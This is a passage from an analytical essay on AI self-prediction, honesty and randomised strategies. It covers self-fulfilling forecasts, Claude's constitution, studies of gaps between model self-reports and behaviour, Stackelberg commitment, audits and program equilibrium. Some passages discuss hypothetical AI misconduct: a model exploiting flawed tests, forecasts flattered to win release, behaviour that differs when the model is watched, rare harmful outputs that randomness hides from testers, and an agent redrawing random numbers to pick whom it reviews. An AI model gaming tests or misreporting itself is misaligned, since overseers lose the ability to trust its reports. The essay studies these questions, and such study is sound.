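The party guest will be right whether they say "I'll be there" or "I'll stay in." Both reports have a Brier penalty of zero, so accuracy gives the guest no reason to prefer one.

In other cases, accuracy favours a report regardless of its consequences. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, and three forecasts are self-consistent: 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier penalty, 0.09, although the bank's customers would much prefer the first. The paper's formula implies that a forecast of 100% would raise the probability of a run to 94.6% and have a penalty of only 0.054, so an AI that only minimised this penalty would announce that a run was certain.

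If the AI instead adjusted its forecast as if the forecast had no influence, it would end at 10% from any starting point below 60% and at 90% from any starting point above 60%. Either forecast would be honest, but the starting point would have determined the bank's chances.

When a person could give any of several self-reports and each would be true if given, choosing among them is partly choosing what to do. The guest has what Velleman calls epistemic freedom, so evidence can't settle which answer to give. They need reasons for going or staying, as people ordinarily do when deciding. When a guest says "I'll be there", the host normally understands this as a decision and isn't deceived.

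The guest would be dishonest if they presented their choice as a fact they had discovered. Suppose the guest would rather stay in and says "I'm afraid I'll probably be too tired", knowing that they would come if the host expected them. The prediction comes true, but it misleads the host into thinking the matter was already settled. Saying "I'll come if you're counting on me" is more honest, because the host then knows that the outcome depends on what the host expects.

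The same distinction matters when a developer asks a model how often it would exploit a flaw in a test. If the model tends to act as it has said it will, "never" and "always" could both be accurate. The developer would want the model to say "never" and act accordingly, but would also need to know that its behaviour depends on being asked. If the model would exploit the flaw when nobody asked, "never" is true only for the case where someone did, and the other case probably matters more. A fuller answer would also say what the model does when it hasn't first predicted its behaviour.

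### What Anthropic asks of Claude

As part of being honest with the people and companies entitled to instruct it, Anthropic asks Claude to try to be consistent and "to accurately predict your own behaviors". An agent that acts with a fixed probability of 0.7 can predict itself accurately by reporting 0.7, and the mildly defiant agent can do so by reporting 0.6.

Whether they meet the first request depends on what consistency means. A model that mixes its actions would have to stop if consistency means taking the same action every time, but a steady 70/30 mix is consistent if it means following the same policy. A related request, that Claude behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, fits the second reading better.

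Bob can't accurately predict his behaviour by naming an action. He could give the conditional answer or become less defiant, and either would be a reasonable way to try to meet the request, since it covers consistency as well as prediction. He could also decline. Anthropic lets Claude keep information about itself private, but treats deliberately vague answers as "epistemic cowardice" if they are meant to avoid controversy or placate someone. Bob's explanation that any action he named would be wrong is specific, whereas "it depends" would be vague if it came from a model that knew it did A 95% of the time and didn't want to admit it.

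A model can meet the constitution's request for accurate self-prediction and still behave badly, for example by saying it will exploit a flawed test and then doing so. When either of two reports would make itself true, both would be accurate, so the model has to choose between them using the constitution's other requirements, such as those about ethics and safety.

### Wrong reports and dishonest ones

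The online edition of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". A model that answers questions about itself by repeating its principles may therefore describe how its developer hopes it will behave rather than how it behaves.

Such an answer can be wrong without being dishonest, because Oesterheld and colleagues define honesty by what the forecaster believes. If a model sincerely reports that it rarely gives in to users but gives in half the time, its report is very inaccurate but not dishonest. The defiant agent that reports 0.575 is off by less than four percentage points, but its report is slightly dishonest because the agent knows it is wrong.

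Evidence from 2026 suggests that models' descriptions of themselves are often wrong. Earlier studies mostly used personality tests designed for people, so their poor results might have come from asking models about traits that don't apply to them. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about chatbot behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five traits the questionnaire measured.

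The models' answers were very stable from one run to the next, but they barely matched people's ratings of the models' behaviour. The average correlation was 0.09, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.18. The ratings were informative, since human raters and a panel of AI judges agreed fairly well (correlation 0.51). The models did best on verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40, though even this could have been chance. On caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded.

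These correlations compare models, so they don't show that any particular statement was false. All 25 models could have described themselves roughly correctly, and their self-reports could still have ranked them in the wrong order. But the models' reactions to their own reports can't explain the gap, because Contreras put each questionnaire item in a new conversation, separate from the user prompts.

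The results also show a danger in using AI to check self-reports. The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness (how well they adapt to and engage with the user) correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A developer who relied on the AI judges alone might have concluded that the models described this trait fairly accurately.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar gap in the advice models give. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and told 25 models to recommend one. The models often agreed that people should think before acting, then recommended the impulsive option.

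Randomness can't explain much of this gap. Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled 20 recommendations per dilemma at temperature 1. Even when people were evenly divided, a model gave its more common recommendation in over 91% of its replies on average. So if the model had known which option it would recommend, a flat "I would recommend A" would usually have been close to the truth.

None of this shows that the models were lying. Contreras suggests that post-training may teach models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. The flattering forecasts that Blandfort and Pawar found could have the same cause. To show dishonesty, researchers would need evidence that a model had the right answer and gave a different one. For example, a model might forecast its behaviour accurately when only accuracy was rewarded, but give a more flattering forecast when it expected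 the forecast to affect whether its developer released it.

A sincere answer can still be overconfident. A model isn't calibrated if it confidently tells a user that it is cautious when its only evidence about itself is having read that models' self-descriptions are poor guides to their behaviour. It would do better to say that it doesn't know and that the user should test it.

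## Committing to a policy that others can predict

An agent that plays rock, paper, scissors can truthfully tell its opponent that it picks each move at random a third of the time without giving the opponent an advantage. The opponent can then predict the agent's policy but not its individual moves. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to AI agents that others can analyse before dealing with them. An analyst might learn only the agent's probabilities, which wouldn't help in rock, paper, scissors, or might also predict the output of the agent's random number generator and so win every game.

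The timing of the draw also matters. Suppose the robot's owner rolls a die to decide whether to send a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper or one that always plays scissors. The overall odds of each move are the same, but anyone who analyses the robot learns its move, because the draw has already happened.

The minimax theorem implies that a player in a zero-sum game loses nothing by publishing their optimal mixed strategy. In other games, a player can gain by publishing a mixed strategy.

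### When announcing the odds pays

A small game associated with the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm shows how. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, which gives her 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower foresees this and plays Left, so the leader gets 2. If she can commit to Down and show him that she has, he plays Right and she gets 3.

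She does even better by committing to a mixture. If she plays Up with probability 0.49, the follower expects 0.49 from Left and 0.51 from Right, so he plays Right. Her average payoff is then 0.49 × 4 + 0.51 × 3 = 3.49. If she plays Up with probability exactly 0.5, he is indifferent, and she gets 3.5 if he breaks the tie in her favour.

In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) stresses that committing to a mixture differs from choosing at random which act to commit to. If the follower sees the result of the leader's coin toss, he plays Left after Up and Right after Down, and she averages only 2.5. She gains only if he knows the odds but not the result. Stating her intentions isn't enough either, because without a binding commitment she would always prefer to play Up when the time came, and the follower would expect that.

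Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) show in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that in almost every game of this kind, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The gain can be large. In the game with uneven prizes that Foster gave to language models, Row's equilibrium payoff is $1.875 when her large prize is $8. If she could commit to playing Top 49% of the time, Column would do slightly better with Left than with Right, so Row would average $4.43.

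However, the best mixture tends to be fragile. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that, for almost all payoffs, the leader has a single best commitment, and it is either a pure strategy or a mixture that leaves the follower indifferent between the reply she wants and one that hurts her. Zero-sum games are an exception. In the example, the leader's payoff falls from 3.5 to 1.5 if the follower breaks the tie by playing Left. Playing Up 49% of the time removes the tie, but if the follower then plays Left by mistake, he loses only 0.02 while she loses 2. If she plays Up 40% of the time instead, she averages 3.4 and he loses 0.2 by making the same mistake, so he has more reason to avoid it. Giving up 0.1 seems a small loss for that protection.

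### Audits and patrols

Random audits work the same way. In the earlier example, an audit rate of 10% made evasion and honesty equally attractive, and the taxpayer evaded some of the time. But if the tax office binds itself to a rate of 10.1%, evasion loses $10 on average, and a taxpayer who cares only about money stops. The office is then tempted to audit less, because auditing honest people costs money and finds nothing. Unless a law or a fixed budget holds it to the published rate, taxpayers have no reason to believe it will keep to that rate.

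Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in an abstract that The Living Library reproduces, warn that full transparency can let tax cheats and terrorists game audits and security screening. This is a good objection to publishing a rule such as "audit every return above $200,000", because people would know exactly what to avoid. It is a weaker objection to publishing an audit rate that already makes evasion unprofitable.

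In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to choose where to put vehicle checkpoints, and in November they began using it to assign dog patrols to terminals. In *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) treat the police as the leader and several types of attacker as followers. They assume that an attacker can watch the checkpoints for long enough to learn the odds but doesn't know where the police will be on a given day. The police enter their constraints, and the program calculates the best mixture and draws a schedule from it. For example, if two of three possible checkpoints are much more valuable than the third, it might choose those two together 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time.

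The weights matter as much as the randomness. In simulations for one Friday, three dog teams assigned with the calculated weights scored 1.37, while six teams assigned with equal probabilities scored −1.47. These scores depend on the program's estimates of what each attack would be worth, so they don't measure how much safer the airport became. Officers made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people bringing weapons in by car, but Pita and colleagues had no comparison group. They also report that the police had previously alternated checkpoints, much like tennis players who change direction too often.

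Officers can override the schedule, for instance when they have intelligence about a particular road. Frequent overrides would change the mixture that an attacker observes, so the program warns officers when they force an unlikely checkpoint or forbid a likely one. Similar systems have since scheduled air marshals, Coast Guard patrols and ticket inspections, according to Bulinski and colleagues.

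Brazil's government has used a public lottery since 2003 to choose which municipalities to audit, from those with up to 500,000 inhabitants, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%. This estimate doesn't measure how much a municipality behaves better because it can't foresee the next draw.

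### When others need to foresee the act

Randomising has no such advantage when the other party wants to help the agent or rely on it. Someone who promises to collect a friend from the airport and then tosses a coin to decide whether to go has no opponent to confuse, and will leave the friend stranded half the time.

In Newcomb's problem, the value of being predictable depends on how the predictor responds to an agent that randomizes. Suppose the predictor knows only the agent's probability of one-boxing (taking only the closed box) and fills that box with the same probability. Each percentage point by which the agent lowers its probability of one-boxing then costs it $9,990 on average. But if the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing is more likely than not, an agent that one-boxes 51% of the time is guaranteed the $1,000,000 and gets another $490 on average. Under this rule, the agent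 does best by one-boxing only slightly more than half the time.

Kovařík and colleagues show how this can destroy trust. A lender can put $100,000 into a venture that a robot runs for its owner. If the robot cooperates, the lender and the owner each make $20,000. If it defects, the owner keeps the $100,000. Defecting always pays the owner more, so a lender who can't check the robot doesn't invest, and neither of them makes anything.

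Now suppose the lender can pay $2,000 to analyse the robot. If the analysis reveals what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which the robot defects only 2% of the time. The lender analyses it 80% of the time and otherwise trusts it without analysis. The lender averages $17,600, while the owner gets $20,000.

If the analysis reveals only the robot's probabilities, cooperation breaks down. The owner can replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because the lender would still rather trust it than walk away. For the same reason, the owner can keep lowering the probability until it reaches five in six, where the lender expects to break even before paying for the analysis. The analysis is then never worth $2,000, so the lender stops buying it and walks away as before.

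The lender can prevent this if a safer loan is available that earns each side $10,000 when the robot cooperates and transfers only $25,000 from the lender to the owner when it defects. If the robot cooperated less than about 88% of the time, the lender would choose the safer loan, which the owner doesn't want. The owner therefore has a reason not to lower the rate past 88%, and both sides profit if the analysis is cheap enough.

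### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who choose once and independently both defect.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) lets the players submit programs that can read each other's code. Both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both players therefore cooperate and get 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, so Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

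He generalises the result to any game with finitely many players and strategies. Programs of this type can sustain any combination of strategies, including mixed ones, that gives each player at least the payoff they could get if all the others tried to minimise it.

A mixed strategy appears in the code as a set of probabilities, so the programs can read each other's policies but not the results of the random draws. Seeing only the policy was disastrous for the lender, who would accept a drop from 100% to 99%. Tennenholtz's programs punish that drop, because changing the number changes the program's text.

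The same strictness makes the arrangement brittle, because a program that behaves identically but has an extra space or a renamed variable would also be punished. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that responds to behaviour instead. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against its own and copies the opponent's move.

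Two such programs would simulate each other forever without the 5%. With it, each simulation has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts about 20 steps on average, and the cooperative answer then passes back up. Both programs therefore always cooperate, so in this case a little randomness inside a program makes its final act perfectly predictable to a partner. A program that always defects against either of them gets 5 only one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2.

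Oesterheld's design has limits with three or more players, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) proposes a more general version. The new programs can achieve the full range of outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem, but only with a shared source of randomness, which any programs that rely on simulation would need.

Language models can now write and read such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, but models did significantly worse on programs that used randomness. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a program that cooperates with probability 0.95 in each round cooperates in all ten only about 60% of the time.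 Even a reader who understood the program perfectly would often be wrong about a single run. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that code has an advantage over a model's weights, because regulators and security teams can inspect and test a policy written as a program before deployment.

### Predictable given an assumption

Nesov's proof-based agent acts contrary to any proof of what it will do. But others couldn't cooperate with it if they couldn't predict anything about its decision.

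Nesov answers that an act that can't be predicted outright can still be predicted given an assumption. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent only needs to prove "if I cooperate, the other will too" and "if I defect, the other will too", not "I will cooperate" or "the other will cooperate". It can then compare the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with the payoff of 1 for mutual defection, and choose to cooperate. The diagonal step doesn't block these conditional statements.

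He applies the idea to a version of Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor and a powerful agent. If the agent simulates the predictor first, it learns what is in the opaque box, and then it seems to gain $1,000 by taking both boxes, whatever it has learned. Even the weak predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000 because it could learn the box's contents before choosing.

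In the proposed remedy, the predictor fills the box only if it can prove that the agent will take only that box. The agent takes both boxes if it works out early in its reasoning that the predictor expects one-boxing. If the agent's reasoning is sound, this rule keeps it from working out the prediction too early, but it can still prove that the box will be full if it takes only that box. Nesov hoped that both would then settle on one-boxing and listed the proof as an open problem. Another forum member, Wei Dai, asked how an agent would know which parts of the world to avoid predicting, and Nesov replied that he hadn't proposed a complete decision procedure.

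Conditional predictability is common in ordinary bargaining. Two countries negotiating over weapons may not know whether either will disarm, but may still be confident that each will disarm if and only if the other does. That confidence makes an agreement possible, even if neither country can predict whether they will sign it.

### Many copies of one model

A company that uses a language model to negotiate or set prices shares its negotiator with everyone else who uses that model. Foster points out that an opponent who learns how one copy behaves could exploit others with similar prompts and settings. Suppose ten users each have a copy play the game with uneven prizes, and all ten copies play Top. An opponent who knows this can play Right against the next user's copy and expect $2 instead of the equilibrium $1.50, even though that copy has never played before.

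An opponent loses most of this advantage if every copy uses the right mixture of actions and makes its own independent random draws. Someone who watches a thousand copies then learns only the odds, which are safe to reveal. But if the copies share a random seed, seeing one copy's act can reveal the next one's.

Sharing a policy across copies of a model can also help. A leader who plays once has trouble convincing a follower that she will play Up 49% of the time, but a model's developer could point to a record of thousands of plays. Two copies that need to coordinate can both pick the first option on a list, whereas they would often choose different options if each picked independently at random.

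Models seem to respond to this kind of similarity. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves, so they were responding to the correlation rather than the identity. After observing a model in only five to ten scenarios, Za and colleagues could predict about half the variation in its behaviour in new ones. An overseer could use this method to assess a model before releasing it, and an opponent could use it to predict what the model will do.

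### Checking a random decision afterwards

Suppose a company's agent uses an external random-number generator to send each expense claim to a human reviewer with a published probability of 30%. Over 1,000 claims, an auditor should find about 300 reviews, and a total below 272 or above 328 would be suspicious. But the auditor can't tell from the total whether the agent picked any particular employee fairly, because the agent could send exactly 300 claims for review and choose them all from one department.

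Publishing the code doesn't solve this. An article on the LSE blog explains that an expert can confirm that a computerised lottery's software is written to select at random and still be unable to reproduce the draw that chose the winner.

The agent could also abuse a genuine generator by drawing repeatedly until it got the result it wanted. Foster allowed his models up to four draws per decision, which would let an agent review a disliked employee's claim 76% of the time, even though every number in the log would be authentic.

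People can check a single random draw if the random number is fixed in advance. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a scheme by the computer scientist Ed Felten for choosing which airport passengers to search. The security agency picks a random value in the morning and, in effect, seals it in an envelope. At the end of the day, the public opens the envelope and checks that the agency selected people by the announced method. If someone else publicly adds a number after the sealing, the agency can't choose a convenient value. The company could do the same by sealing one number per claim and allowing no redraws. Employees could then verify a review afterward without being able to foresee it.

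### Choosing what to make predictable

Verification after the fact is enough for an expense claim, but a customer deciding whether to send back a faulty laptop needs to know beforehand whether the company's agent will approve a refund. An accurate report that the agent approves 70% of such refunds would meet a norm of honest self-prediction without telling the customer whether theirs will be approved. Nobody is trying to exploit the agent's next decision, so randomising has no benefit and treats customers with identical claims differently. The agent should follow a fixed rule that customers can learn. If the rule attracts fraud, the company can keep it and check a random sample of claims.

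Randomness also makes harmful behavior harder for overseers to detect. If a model does something harmful on average once in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, a tester who runs the prompt 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and users who run it a million times will see it about 1,000 times. If a model always does the same thing in a given situation, testers need to test that situation only once, though they must still think of it. For acts that are dangerous or hard to undo, this seems a decisive reason to avoid randomness, unless an adversary is waiting to exploit a predictable act.

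When an agent faces an adversary, as in patrols, audits and competitive bidding, it should randomise with odds that it can safely reveal. Only the adversary must be unable to predict each draw, so an operator could show the draw to an overseer before the agent acts on it, much as the tennis player signals to a partner. The overseer could then stop a bad decision, but the draw could leak from one more place.
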